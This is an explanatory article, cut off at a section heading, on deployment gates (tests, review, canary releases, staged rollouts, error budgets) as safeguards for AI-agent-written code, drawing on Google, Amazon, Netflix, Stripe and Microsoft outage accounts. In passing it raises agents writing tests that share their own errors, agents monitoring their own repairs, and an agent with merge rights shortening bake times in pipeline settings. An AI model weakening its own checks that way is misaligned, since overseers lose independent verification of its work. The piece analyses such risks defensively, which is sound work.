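# Deployment gates as a safety control for code written by AI agents

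## How a change reaches production, and what an agent can take over

A deployment gate is a check that a software change must pass before it moves to the next stage on its way to users. Some gates act before release, such as automated tests and a colleague's review. Others act during release, when the team gives the new version to a small part of its users, watches for problems, and returns to the old version if any appear. Companies that run large online services depend on gates because changes are the most common cause of failures in such services. At Google, new code and new settings trigger a majority of incidents, according to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's published guidance on reliability.

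These practices developed around human programmers, but AI agents now write many of the changes. An AI agent is a program in which a language model edits files, runs commands and acts on the results. A change to code, tests or settings is agent-authored if an AI agent wrote it, regardless of who approves it.

Programmers usually propose a change through a pull request, a request to add an edit to a project's shared code. *Octoverse* (2026), the annual report of GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, found that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of the site's pull requests in September 2026, or 110 million, up from 17 percent in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, explains that GitHub counts only first drafts by agents it can detect, so the figures are minimums and do not measure lines of code. EconoTimes'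 *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that they also do not measure the quality of the software.

Agents also start releases. Vercel, which hosts web applications, reported that coding agents started more than half of the deployments on its platform as of September 2026. In a June announcement, it had put the share six months before that at under 3 percent. Both figures include previews, which are temporary copies of a site where someone can inspect a change before release. Because agents create a great many previews, *The Rollback Is the Product*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), interprets the figure as a measure of who starts a change, not of what reaches customers.

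### From the edit to the merge

Suppose an online shop takes 10 percent off orders of $200 or more, and the owner wants the discount to start at $100. A programmer edits one line and opens a pull request, which shows colleagues the old line beside the new one. Opening the request triggers continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests every proposed change before it joins the shared code.

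The build turns the source code into a runnable program. It fails if the programmer has misspelled a function name or asked for a library that does not exist. A successful build does not show whether $100 is the right threshold.

Unit tests then run small pieces of the program on their own. One might pass an order of exactly $100 to the discount rule and expect a price of $90. That expected price is the test oracle, the part of a test that states the correct result. The test fails if the programmer wrote "more than 100" where the owner meant "100 or more", but only because somebody thought to try exactly $100. Unit tests also run in an artificial setting. At Amazon they typically simulate the other services that the code calls, as its engineer Clare Liguori explained in an article that AWS (2021), the company's cloud division, reprinted in comments to the US standards agency NIST. If the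 shop's simulated price catalogue returns dollars and the real one returns cents, the rule passes every unit test and then gives 10 percent off a $1 order in production.

End-to-end tests would expose that mistake. They run a complete copy of the shop, fill a basket, pay, and compare the receipt with the expected total. AWS runs such tests against real dependencies partly to check the assumptions behind the simulated ones. End-to-end tests cover only the customer journeys somebody scripted, in an environment that resembles the live shop but doesn't match it exactly.

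In review, a colleague reads the change. At Amazon, a member of the service team must approve every change, and the pipeline, the automated stages leading to release, blocks any change without approval. Reviewers there judge whether the code is correct, whether it has enough tests, whether existing monitoring will cover it, and whether the team can safely undo it. A reviewer can also compare the change with what the owner asked for, which no build or test does directly. However, reading code gives a poor idea of how it behaves under heavy traffic, and reviewers see mainly the changed lines, so they can miss faults in how those lines interact with the rest of the code.

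Once a change is approved, it is merged into the shared code. Teams run automated tests at different points. Gergely's *Shipping to Production* describes a typical thorough process in which tests run on every pull request. At Amazon, the merge starts the pipeline's build and tests. The pipeline then runs without supervision, so review is the last time an engineer examines the change before it reaches customers.

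### From the merge to full release

A change enters production, the live system, through a canary, which is a small part of the service that receives the change first. Engineers compare the canary with the unchanged remainder, called the control. According to Google, this extra gate is needed because test environments are never identical to production and tests rarely cover every scenario, so some defects will reach customers whatever the team does beforehand. AWS calls this stage "one-box", and it typically serves at most 10 percent of the requests in its region or data-centre zone. AWS uses "canary" for scripted requests that exercise a service continuously.

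The canary stage can detect only faults that affect what the team measures, usually error rates, response times and the load on the machines. If the new discount rule crashes on baskets that contain a gift card, checkout errors rise on the canary while the control stays steady, and an alarm goes off. This is a visible fault, meaning that it affects a monitored measure while the change is under observation. A silent fault does harm without affecting any monitored measure. For example, if the rule takes 10 percent off twice when the customer also holds a coupon, pages still load quickly and payments succeed, but the shop loses money on every such order. Whether a fault is silent depends on the measures chosen, and a chart of the average discount per order would reveal this one.

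If the canary shows no trouble, a staged rollout releases the change to successively larger parts of the service, with a health check between stages. The sample pipeline in the AWS article has five waves. The first is a region that receives few requests, to limit any harm. The second is a busy region, where customers are likely to exercise all of the new code. The third wave covers three regions, the fourth up to twelve, and the fifth the rest.

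Bake time is how long a change must run at one stage before it may advance. Amazon's typical pipeline waits at least one hour after each one-box stage, 12 hours after the first regional wave and two to four hours after each later wave. It can also wait for a minimum number of requests, because an hour without customers doesn't test the change. The full rollout takes four or five business days. A fault that first shows after the bake time has ended is called a delayed fault. For example, a mistake in the discount may surface only when the shop closes its monthly accounts, and by then every region has it.

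The stages exist to limit the blast radius, the share of users or systems that one bad change can harm. Slack lists "blast radius control" among the aims of its deployment work, along with earlier detection and faster repair. The damage a canary prevents depends on its size and how quickly the fault triggers an alarm.

When an alarm goes off, an engineer or the deployment system can do a rollback, which returns the software to an earlier version. Amazon's deployment system monitors the alarms through the rollout and the bake time, and often starts the rollback before the engineer on duty responds. It restores the last known good, the stored version it treats as safe. According to paddo, the payments company Stripe released its payment interfaces 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, though Stripe did not say how many of the rollbacks were caused by false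 alarms.

A rollback restores the previous version of the program but doesn't reverse what the new version did. It doesn't unsend email, return transferred money or restore deleted database columns. The shop can withdraw its discount rule within minutes, but it will already have charged some customers the wrong price.

A former Facebook employee gave Gergely an example of the stages working as intended. A change had broken one type of advertisement and would have cost the company a great deal of money. It passed the first of four stages, a test environment with automated checks, which made it an escape, meaning a fault that gets through a gate meant to stop it. Unusual readings on the health metrics stopped it at the second stage, where Facebook's own staff use the new version, before it reached the public.

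### Two different comparisons

A test compares the program's behaviour with an oracle, while a canary compares the new version with the old one, so each can miss faults that the other can catch. The discount rule provides examples of both cases.

If the old and new versions both charge sales tax on the price before the discount, which is wrong, the canary and control will make the same mistake at the same rate, and comparing them won't reveal it. A test whose oracle has the correct total will fail at once. Conversely, if the new version crashes when a basket contains a gift card and nobody wrote a test for that case, the tests won't catch the crash, but customers will put gift cards in their baskets within the hour and the canary's error rate will rise.

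Some faults pass both. If the programmer misreads "10% off" as "$10 off" and writes the same mistake into the test, the code's output matches the oracle. The order of exactly $100 gets the correct discount, but larger orders get too small a discount without causing a crash.

A canary can also raise an alarm over a correct change. For example, lowering the threshold for a discount gives it to more customers, so revenue per order may fall, as the owner intended. A canary doesn't need the right answer for each input, but a person does have to decide which changes in the metrics count as harm and how large they must be. Google warns that strict limits cause false alarms and loose ones let bad releases through.

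### Four degrees of delegation

An agent can take over varying amounts of this process. At a minimum, it writes the code, and people still write the tests, review the change, merge it and watch the release. This removes the scrutiny that programmers give their own code as they write it. Someone who writes a discount rule by hand has to think about what happens at exactly $100, and may go back to the owner to ask. When an agent writes the rule, the testers and the reviewer have to consider that question instead. They also have more to read. Rojas reports that about 87 percent of agent-started pull requests on GitHub change several files, compared with 79 percent of those without detected agent involvement.

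When the agent also writes the tests, they no longer provide an independent check, because the agent's reading of the request determines both what the code does and what counts as correct. The agent can write a misguided test, which passes on faulty code and fails on the corrected code, and so blocks the fix. Experiments have examined how often tests share the errors of the code they check. The usual countermeasure is a held-out test, which the author of the code can neither read nor change.

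Agents routinely work on tests. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found that, in a sample of merged agent pull requests, 69 percent of those from OpenAI's Codex and 47.5 percent of those from Anthropic's Claude Code changed a test file. The count does not distinguish adding a useful test from weakening an old one. Human programmers have also long written tests for their own code. The checklist that AWS reproduces for its reviewers includes a question for the code's author, "Did you write new unit tests for this change?" The reviewer provided the independent check by judging the tests along with the code.

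At the next degree, the agent also merges and deploys the change without a second reader. Vercel describes agents that can write code, open a pull request, inspect the preview and ship to production without human intervention. Estimates of how often people skip the review vary widely. Amplifying looked at 268 agent pull requests that established projects had merged between 30 July and 28 August 2026, and found a human reviewer other than the author on 44 percent of them. Jellyfish, which sells analytics to engineering departments, reported in August 2026 that AI tools supplied the only review for 0.7 percent of merged changes at the median company and for 3.5 percent or more at the companies furthest along. Amplifying studied public projects, and its other 56 percent includes changes that nobody reviewed, while Jellyfish studied corporate customers and counted changes that an AI tool had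 reviewed. Neither figure measures how much unread code reaches production overall.

The canary and the staged rollout remain in place at this degree, provided the agent cannot alter them. Amazon, like many companies, stores its pipeline settings as code, so the order of the waves and the length of the bake times are set in files that a programmer edits like any others. An agent with permission to merge changes to those files could shorten the bake times.

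At the highest degree, the agent also monitors the running service and repairs it, so nothing independent of the agent checks whether the service is healthy or whether the repair worked. In *Ship code safely at AI speed with Bits Release*, Shiban and Turbat describe a product of this kind from their company, the monitoring firm Datadog. The tool reads a pull request, writes a plan of what to verify after release, and follows the rollout. If something fails, a companion tool looks for the cause and opens a pull request with a fix.

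In the vendor's example, a furniture shop's new chat assistant returns empty recommendations while the servers report no errors and response times look normal. The tool finds the fault by using the assistant as a shopper would, and traces it to a permission that the test environment had and production lacked. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the mechanism is plausible, and a check tailored to the purpose of a change can reveal a fault that triggers no errors. However, the tool bases its plan on the pull request, so if the request misstates the discount, the check may confirm the wrong price. Vercel, which has built a similar repair loop into its platform, still requires human approval for the repairs and expects to need less of it over time.

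Dauginis and Chen argued in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* (November 2025) that canaries could keep bad AI-written code away from customers as its volume grows. At their company, CloudKitchens, more than 80 percent of service releases already go through one. The argument is persuasive because a crash at the checkout raises the error rate by the same amount whether a person or an agent wrote the line. The value of a test oracle, however, depends on where the expected answer came from. Review, alarm limits and bake times fall somewhere between the two, depending on what the agent has permission to change. Several of the outages that test these gates involved no AI, but they are evidence of how the gates behave with any author. Comparing them with the incidents and experiments in which agents did write the code helps to show which part of the protection depends on who wrote the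 patch.

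## Google's canary method and how much damage it prevents

The effect of a canary is easier to quantify than that of other gates, because the harm from a bad release depends largely on how many requests reach it and how long it runs. Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook*, a guide for engineers who keep large services running, describes the procedure. To follow it, a team must be able to send a change to part of the service, check whether that part is healthy, and hold back the rest of the release until the check is complete.

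### From the first split to the decision

Google's example is a small web service that returns information such as the price of a product. The engineers set the new version to fail 20 percent of requests, to show how a canary handles a serious fault. They send 5 percent of the traffic to the new version and leave the other 95 percent, the control, on the old one.

Both versions run at the same time. Google calls it risky to replace the whole service at once and compare its error rate with that of the days before, because traffic varies a great deal over time. After a Monday release, the team would be comparing a working day with a weekend, and couldn't tell whether the new version or the day of the week had changed the error rate.

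The team also decides how large the canary should be and how long it should run. The canary has to receive enough requests to represent the whole service, which takes more requests if the service handles many kinds. Time of day also matters, because a fault that appears only under heavy load probably won't show at three in the morning. If the service works through long jobs, such as encoding videos, the canary has to last at least as long as one job. The release schedule limits how long the canary can run, so a team that releases 20 times a day needs a much shorter canary than one that releases weekly.

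Google advises ranking metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and keeping the top few, perhaps a dozen at most. For the price service, the best metrics are response codes, which record whether each request succeeded, and response time. Processor load is a poor choice because it can rise without harming users. This causes false alarms, and operators who see too many of them may start to ignore the canary or turn it off. Some response codes are also ambiguous. The code 404, "not found", appears when the server wrongly stops serving a page, but also when a user follows a broken link on a forum. Google suggests leaving such codes out and having a separate probe request a page that should exist.

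The engineers then compare the two groups, and they have to record errors separately for each version. If 5 percent of the traffic has a 20 percent error rate, the error rate of the whole service rises by only 1 percentage point, which may look like ordinary noise, but the fault is obvious in the canary's own error rate. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and the team judges it by errors over the past hour, half of the data also comes from before the canary started, and an unrelated problem in that half can make a good release look bad.

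If the canary's error rate is too far from the control's, the pipeline pauses and rolls back, or calls an engineer. Otherwise, the release continues. Google also describes a canary that runs in several stages. The first stage is small and is judged on crashes and failed requests. Later stages are larger, which provides enough data for subtler metrics.

Comparing the canary only with the control can mislead, because the two often share databases and networks. If the new version overloads a shared database, both groups slow down, and the difference between them may stay small even though every customer is affected. Google therefore recommends also checking the service against a fixed standard.

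### The error budget

That standard is the service-level objective (SLO), a target for how reliable the service should be. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company usually measures availability as the share of requests that succeed, because uptime means little for a worldwide service that is nearly always working for some users.

The error budget is the amount of failure that a service's target allows. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) uses an imaginary game service with a target of 99.9 percent. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them may fail. If the service exceeds its budget for the preceding four weeks, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent bugs. If a single incident uses more than 20 percent of the budget, the team must write a review that includes at least one top-priority repair.

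A canary uses this budget in proportion to the traffic it exposes to a fault. Google points out that a small enough canary can run continuously. Suppose 99.95 percent of a service's requests succeed and its target is 99.9 percent. The service has 0.05 percent of its requests to spare, so a canary could permanently take 0.05 percent of the traffic, and the service would still meet its target even if every canary request failed. However, such a small canary gathers evidence slowly.

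### Waves at Amazon and statistics at Netflix

Amazon applies the same idea to geography by releasing changes in waves. Releasing to its 24 regions one at a time would be safest, but according to AWS a change could then take weeks to reach everyone. The one-box stage, the small first step of each wave, has its own alarms because a fault there might not affect enough traffic to set off the alarm for the whole service. The pipeline also won't start a new deployment while a serious alarm is active, unless an engineer overrides the block to release a fix.

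Netflix automates the judgement with Kayenta, an open-source tool it built with Google. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips describe how a team routes a small share of traffic, for example 1 percent, to the new version. The team also starts fresh copies of the old version as the control, typically with three copies of each version. A program that has just started can behave differently from one that has run for weeks, so comparing the new version with long-running machines could confuse the effects of a restart with the effects of the change.

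The tool then tests each metric separately. *How canary judgment works*, from the documentation for Spinnaker, the release system that includes Kayenta, lists the main results: the canary's values are significantly higher than the control's, significantly lower, or not significantly different. The usual method is the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the measurements from both groups together and calculates whether one group has more of the high ranks than chance would explain. Kayenta then combines the weighted results into a score from 0 to 100. A good score promotes the release, a poor one triggers a rollback, and a marginal one can send the release to a person for approval.

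Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that Netflix developers using the tool applied the Mann-Whitney test repeatedly as data came in, hoping to find faults early. The test's stated false alarm rate holds only if developers apply it once, and each extra test made them more likely to mistake a random fluctuation for a fault. Testing only at the end would avoid this, but would leave a severe fault running for the whole canary.

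They use a sequential test, which keeps the probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the team checks the results. The canary can therefore stop at the first clear evidence of harm. They added a second stopping rule for healthy releases, which ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter. Without this rule, a test of a harmless change could run forever.

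Lindon and colleagues also argue against comparing averages. Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the start of a film, and a release can leave the average delay unchanged while making the longest delays longer. This hurts viewers with slow connections most, and they are the most likely to cancel. The sequential test compares the whole distribution instead. Let F(x) be the share of plays that start within x milliseconds. The new version is acceptable if F_new(x) ≥ F_old(x) for every x, meaning that at least as large a share of plays starts within any given time. The test raises an alarm when the data rule this out for some x.

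### How many requests a canary saves

The damage from a fault that makes requests fail is a simple product:

failed requests = requests per second × canary share × failure probability × seconds to rollback

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second, and a new version fails 20 percent of the requests it handles for 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds. At full release, the new version's share of traffic is 1, so 1,000 × 1 × 0.2 × 1,800 = 360,000 requests fail. In a 5 percent canary, 18,000 fail.

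At this rate the service receives about 2.4 billion requests in four weeks, and a target of 99.9 percent allows about 2.4 million of them to fail. The full release uses 15 percent of this error budget in half an hour, and the canary uses 0.7 percent.

Dauginis and Chen make a similar estimate for food orders at CloudKitchens. If the company handles 1,000 orders a minute and a 5 percent canary runs for three minutes before rollback, a bad release can affect 150 customers, which they considered too many. In their first system, the smallest canary was one additional copy of the service, so its share of traffic depended on how many copies were already running. For a service with two copies, the smallest canary took 25 percent of the traffic. The company then moved the split into its load balancer, which distributes requests and can send a new version any share the team chooses.

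Google notes that its own version of the model assumes a uniform load and covers only availability, so it leaves out harms such as data leaks. The formula also assumes that the canary is isolated. If the new version writes damaged records to a database that the control reads, the harm spreads beyond 5 percent of the traffic and outlasts the rollback.

### Faults too rare for the canary to reveal

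The time to rollback includes the time it takes to notice the fault, which is negligible for a serious fault. A 5 percent canary on this service receives 50 requests a second. If 0.1 percent of requests normally fail, the canary has one failure every 20 seconds. With the fault that makes 20 percent of requests fail, it has ten failures every second.

A fault that affects 1 request in 100,000 is much harder to find. The canary receives 180,000 requests in an hour, so the fault adds about 1.8 failures to the 180 or so that would occur anyway. That hourly count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 13 (the square root of 180), so an hour with 182 failures looks normal and the release goes ahead. After a week at full release, the fault has caused about 6,000 failures.

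A longer canary helps, but slowly. After n requests, a fault with failure probability q has added nq failures, while random variation in the ordinary failures is about √(nb), where b is the ordinary failure rate. For the added failures to reach three standard deviations, a common threshold for a clear signal, n must be 9b/q². A fault ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as many requests. For the 5 percent canary, with b at 0.1 percent, this gives:

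| Requests that the fault affects | Added failures per hour | Time to reach three standard deviations | Failures from the fault by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 180 | 3 minutes | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 5 hours | 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8 | 21 days | 900 |

These times are optimistic because they are based on an ordinary failure rate that is known exactly and stays constant. Comparing the canary with a fresh control group of the same size, as Netflix does, doubles the time because the control group's results also vary randomly.

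Doubling the canary's share of traffic halves the time needed to detect a fault but doesn't reduce the harm, because detection still takes the same number of requests and the fault causes the same number of failures first. When the delay comes from a shortage of evidence, a smaller canary only spreads those failures over a longer period. A small canary does reduce damage when the delay comes from the tooling, such as an alarm that takes minutes to go off or a rollback that takes half an hour.

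Comparing whole distributions doesn't remove the limit. Lindon and colleagues start from an inequality that bounds how far a measured distribution may lie from the true one. At 95 percent confidence, if the test checks n measurements only once, the bound is √(ln(40)/(2n)). For an hour of the canary's traffic, that is 0.32 percentage points, about 300 times the share of requests that the rare fault affects.

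A better approach is to lower b by counting different kinds of error separately. Suppose the rare fault produces an error message that otherwise appears once in a million requests. In four hours the canary would record about seven extra errors of a kind that normally occurs less than once in that time, and an engineer would notice. But every additional metric can raise false alarms. If each of a dozen independent metrics has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 46 percent of healthy releases will trigger at least one.

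### What happens when changes arrive faster

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.2 percent of changes contain a fault that the canary misses. The true rate depends on the service and its tests. At this rate, a team that makes 50 changes a day would release one faulty change every ten days and could investigate each one properly, while a team that makes 1,000 changes a day would release two faulty changes every day.

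Faults that the canary catches also use up the error budget. Suppose another 2 percent of changes contain the serious fault from the earlier example, which makes 18,000 requests fail before rollback. At 50 changes a day, this happens once a day and uses about a fifth of the four-week error budget. At 1,000 changes a day, it happens 20 times a day and makes 10 million requests fail in four weeks, more than four times the budget, even though the canary catches every one of these faults. Under Thurgood's policy, the team would have to halt its releases. Rolling back in three minutes instead of 30 would reduce the failures to about 42 percent of the budget. These figures assume that every change goes to one service. A company that spreads its changes over hundreds of services has a separate budget for each.

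The bake time also limits how many canaries a service can run. Google strongly advises running only one at a time, so if each lasts an hour, a service can run at most 24 a day. A service with 50 changes a day would need to test them in batches of about two, and one with 1,000 a day would need batches of about 42. If 2 percent of changes are faulty, a batch of two has a 4 percent chance of containing a faulty change, and a batch of 42 has a 57 percent chance. More than half of the large batches would therefore fail and be rolled back, each with about 40 good changes.

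The team then has to find the faulty change. It can release half of the batch, see whether the fault returns, and keep halving. If one of 42 changes is bad, this takes up to six canaries, or six hours, during which another 250 changes arrive. With a batch of two, the team can read both changes instead.

Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) describe a related effect at Google in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*. When the company freezes releases over a holiday such as Black Friday, developers often keep writing code, and the changes accumulate. They expect more failures than usual in the week after a freeze, because all the waiting changes reach users at once. Amazon manages the same risk on a smaller scale, because its pipelines don't start deployments at night or at weekends, when engineers respond more slowly. AWS warns that if the permitted hours are too short, changes pile up and the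 next deployment is more likely to fail.

The alternative to batching is to let releases overlap. Amazon does this by letting a set of changes enter the first step of the first wave once the previous set has left it. This keeps each set small, but a rollout takes four or five business days, so many sets are in progress at once. At 50 changes a day, more than 200 changes would be partway through rollout at once. At 1,000 a day, there would be more than 4,000.

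Overlapping releases make an alarm harder to interpret. If response times rise while three new versions are running, any of them could be responsible, or two could be interfering with each other. Google warns that overlapping canaries contaminate each other's signals, and that keeping track of them is hardest in an emergency, when engineers most need to understand the system quickly. When one of a team's serious alarms goes off, Amazon's pipelines roll back all of that team's ongoing deployments in the region. This protects customers before anyone knows which change was at fault, but the harmless changes have to be deployed again.

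A team could also shorten the bake time. This clears the queue but leaves less time to gather evidence, so more faults become delayed faults. Amazon allows shorter bake times only for urgent changes such as security fixes, and requires its most senior engineers to examine the case. It also limits how many other changes are in the pipeline at the time, and people actively watch the deployment.

### Results at CloudKitchens and Stripe

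Before CloudKitchens had canaries, bad deployments triggered well over 75 percent of its outages, and finding and undoing one by hand could take more than an hour. Dauginis and Chen report that the canary system blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. It caught 82 percent more than in the second quarter, while canary releases grew by 28 percent, so catches per canary release rose by about 42 percent.

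The two engineers attribute the increase to improvements in the system. For example, it switched to a statistical test for proportions (such as the share of requests that fail) that performs better on small samples. But worse code or more false alarms would also have raised the count. The engineers don't publish the total number of releases or the share of rollbacks that were mistaken, which readers would need to separate these explanations. The company does estimate its false alarms and misses by having people label some randomly chosen releases and a language model classify the rest.

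CloudKitchens reports that the first version of its system missed some types of failure. In one, a developer accidentally deletes an endpoint, an address where a service accepts requests. The new version then produces no measurements for that endpoint to compare with the old version's, and the system can't tell whether the deletion was intentional. In another, a change alters the format of shared data so that only the new version can read it. The old version then produces the errors, so the canary shows fewer errors than the control. CloudKitchens responded by also tracking its most important operations from end to end across several services.

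The figures are weak evidence about code that nobody has read. Dauginis and Chen had not yet seen AI lower the quality of code at their company, and they credit careful human inspection for that.

In its annual letter for 2022, Stripe (2023) reported that it averaged 16.4 deployments a day and that its system automatically rolled back 1,100 deployments that year, or 18 percent of the total, because they did not meet its acceptance criteria. If most of these rollbacks were justified, nearly one deployment in five had a fault that earlier tests had missed, even though those tests would take 50 days to run on a single processor. If most were false alarms, the gate mainly wasted the company's time. Stripe did not say which was the case or how many faults got through, so the count does not measure the gate's accuracy.

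A1 Engineering's *Highlights from Stripe's annual 2023 letter* explains that a change at Stripe starts on a single production machine and advances to 0.5 percent of traffic, then 1, 5 and 20 percent, with pauses in between. With a 0.5 percent canary, the 20 percent fault from the earlier example would cause 1,800 failed requests instead of 18,000. Stripe checks each rollout against 55,000 metrics. If each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a healthy release would trigger 2,750 false alarms, so the system must require much stronger evidence from each metric.

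Stripe has combined a high volume of changes with high reliability. In its 2026 *Opening remarks and product keynote*, the company said that in the previous year it had merged well over a thousand production pull requests a day on average, while its critical interfaces were available 99.9996 percent of the time, or about four failures per million. The arithmetic for 1,000 changes a day therefore applies to one busy service with a slow rollback, and a company with many services and very small first stages can do much better. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe's Minions Ship 1,300 PRs a Week* reports that Stripe's agents write more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week without supervision, but that a person reviews each one after it passes automated tests. Availability also doesn't measure silent faults, such as a payment that succeeds with the wrong fee.

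### Does the author of the change matter?

Nothing in the damage formula depends directly on who wrote the change. Customers determine the traffic, and the pipeline's settings determine the canary share and the bake time. The code determines the failure probability, which can't exceed 1. A visible fault by definition shows during the bake time, so a one-hour canary at 5 percent limits the damage on the example service to 180,000 failed requests, plus those that fail while the rollback runs. For visible faults, the cap on damage per change should therefore be the same for agents and people. This holds only if the author can't alter the pipeline's settings and the canary can't harm the control.

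The total damage has no such cap, because it grows with the number of changes. If agents made half as many visible faults per change as people but produced 20 times as many changes, the total damage from these faults would be ten times as high. If a team went from 50 changes a day to 1,000 with the same fault rate, it would have to cut the damage per fault to a twentieth to keep the total constant. It could roll back in 90 seconds instead of 30 minutes, which takes better machinery. Or it could shrink the canary from 5 percent of traffic to 0.25 percent, but then the fault that affects 1 request in 10,000 would take about four days to show instead of five hours.

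## Cloud outages of 2025 and 2026 that staged release did not stop

Between June 2025 and November 2026, Google, AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft all had large outages that staged rollout failed to contain. None of the companies attributed its outage to code written by AI. All four published detailed accounts of how a gate failed, but they don't report how many bad changes the same gates stopped, so the accounts don't show how often gates fail.

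A canary limits the damage from a fault only if the fault reaches the canary before the rest of the service and causes trouble there before the bake time ends. In each of these outages, at least one of the two conditions was not met.

### How Azure Front Door distributes settings

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives web traffic for customers' applications at more than 210 locations worldwide. It filters out attacks and passes the remaining requests to the right application. Many of Microsoft's own services also depend on it. Each server holds the settings of thousands of customers, so a setting that crashes the server harms all of those customers.

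Microsoft's Azure Front Door service failed twice in October 2025. Three of the managers responsible for it explain how in *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025). The service has two main parts. The control plane accepts customers' changes and translates them into metadata, an internal description of each customer's settings. The data plane consists of the servers that handle traffic according to those settings. For example, if an online shop wants requests for its product photos to go to a different machine, it changes a rule on Microsoft's website, the control plane translates the rule, and data-plane servers worldwide apply it.

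A staged rollout with a protection system called ConfigShield sits between the two planes. New metadata goes to a pre-canary stage, then to canary sites, then to increasingly large waves. It advances only if error rates and response times stay within strict limits, and each check also covers the previous stage again. After a complete rollout, the system saves the configuration as the last known good.

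The speed of a rollout depends on what is changing. Microsoft takes two to three weeks to release new code for Azure Front Door. It updates shared security data, such as known attack signatures, every day, with a bake time of more than 12 hours. Changes to customers' own settings used to reach the whole world in 5 to 10 minutes, a speed that Tiwari and colleagues describe as normal for the industry.

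That matters because settings can crash a server. A bug in the code can stay dormant for the whole two or three weeks because no customer has yet chosen the combination of settings that triggers it. When a customer does, the code has already passed its slow gate, and only the ten-minute gate for settings remains.

Each data-plane server has a master process, which manages the server's settings, and several worker processes, which handle the traffic. In October 2025 a new configuration went through five steps:

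1. The master loaded the configuration and applied it.
2. The workers received it.
3. New requests used the new configuration, while requests already in progress finished on the old one.
4. The server sent positive feedback to the deployment system, which could then continue the rollout.
5. The master freed the memory that the old configuration had occupied.

The last step was asynchronous. It ran later in the background, so a server could report success before completing the work.

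### The bypass on 9 October

On 7 October, a customer's change triggered a defect in the control plane, which produced metadata that the data plane could not process safely. The protection system blocked the metadata from spreading. On 9 October, Microsoft's engineers cleaned up the stuck metadata by hand, using an operation that bypassed the protection system. The bad metadata then spread beyond the canary sites and triggered a second defect, which crashed the master process in the first of the five steps. Microsoft estimated that availability fell by about 6 percent in Europe and 16 percent in Africa.

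The gate had stopped the fault before people took it around the gate, so this was not an escape in the usual sense. Microsoft has since changed its tools and procedures so that cleanup and maintenance go through the same stages and health checks as any other configuration change. This can delay a team that sometimes needs to act faster than its gates allow, but the October cleanup was routine maintenance, and waiting for a health check would have done little harm.

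### The delayed crash on 29 October

Three weeks later, two versions of the control plane processed a different sequence of customer changes and again produced incompatible metadata. Slow code releases make it more likely that two versions will process a sequence of changes, because the old and new versions can both be in use for weeks. Testing either version alone might not reveal the problem.

This time the servers loaded the metadata without trouble. Workers handled requests normally, errors and response times stayed within their limits, and the servers sent positive feedback. The metadata passed every health check and spread worldwide. Because the rollout had succeeded, the system saved it as the new last known good version.

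When the cleanup ran, the master process crashed because of a bug in its reference counting, a method that tracks how many parts of a program still need a piece of memory and frees the memory when the count reaches zero. The crash took down every worker on the same server, and applications worldwide lost their connections.

The crash was obvious, and a canary would have revealed it if it had happened sooner. But the fault was delayed, and no health check during a rollout, however strict, can catch a fault that takes longer to appear than the whole rollout lasts. In a ten-minute rollout, a fault that takes eleven minutes to appear would go undetected. A fault with a shorter delay may also be missed, since each of Microsoft's checks looked back only one stage.

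The corrupted last known good configuration made recovery harder, because an automatic rollback would have restored the metadata that had caused the crash. The system's only evidence that a configuration was safe to return to came from the health checks that the metadata had just passed. Microsoft blocked further changes and, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, began deploying a last known good configuration at 17:40 UTC, presumably an older one. Just over an hour later, it started recovering servers by hand.

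Restoring the right configuration did not immediately restore the service. A second article, *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), explains that a server can normally recover from a crash of its master process in about an hour by reusing a local store of configurations it has already translated. On 29 October a defect in the recovery process invalidated that store, so each server had to fetch and translate hundreds of thousands of customers' configurations again, which took about four and a half hours.

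Under the damage formula for canaries, a fault that reaches all of a service's traffic for four and a half hours causes 180 times as many failed requests as the same fault in a 5 percent canary that runs for 30 minutes, because it affects 20 times as much traffic and lasts nine times as long.

### Microsoft's repairs

Microsoft blocked customers' configuration changes until 5 November while it added safeguards. The most direct repair was to make all configuration processing synchronous, so that a server finishes the work before it reports success. According to Tiwari and colleagues, Microsoft can now detect any data-plane problem caused by incompatible metadata within 10 seconds at each stage. Faults that used to appear late can therefore be caught without a longer wait.

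Microsoft also added stages and lengthened the bake time between them, which increased the time for a worldwide rollout to about 45 minutes. Longer bake times help against unanticipated faults, but customers expect their changes to take effect within minutes, which limits how long the bake times can be. By March 2026, Microsoft had cut the rollout to about 20 minutes, and it planned to reach 15 by the end of April.

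A third repair is a process called Food Taster, which runs on every data-plane server and receives no customer traffic. It loads each new configuration first, and the master process loads the configuration and passes it to the workers only if Food Taster succeeds. If the configuration crashes Food Taster, the server keeps using the old one. In a drill in January 2026, engineers deliberately introduced a faulty configuration. Food Taster crashed, the system halted the update within about five seconds, and customer traffic was not affected. The drill confirms that the mechanism works on the kind of fault it was built to catch, but doesn't measure how well it handles unfamiliar faults. Food Taster also can't reveal a fault that appears only under real traffic, because it handles no requests.

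Other repairs limit the damage once a bad configuration has spread. Workers now keep handling traffic if the master crashes, though they can't accept new settings until the master recovers. If one customer's stored configuration is faulty, the server discards only that configuration instead of the whole store. Engineers can return to any earlier last known good version with a single click. Microsoft has also moved some of its own critical services to separate servers that run on a day-old configuration, so a fault that takes hours to appear should show on the main servers before it reaches those services.

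### Data that travels faster than code

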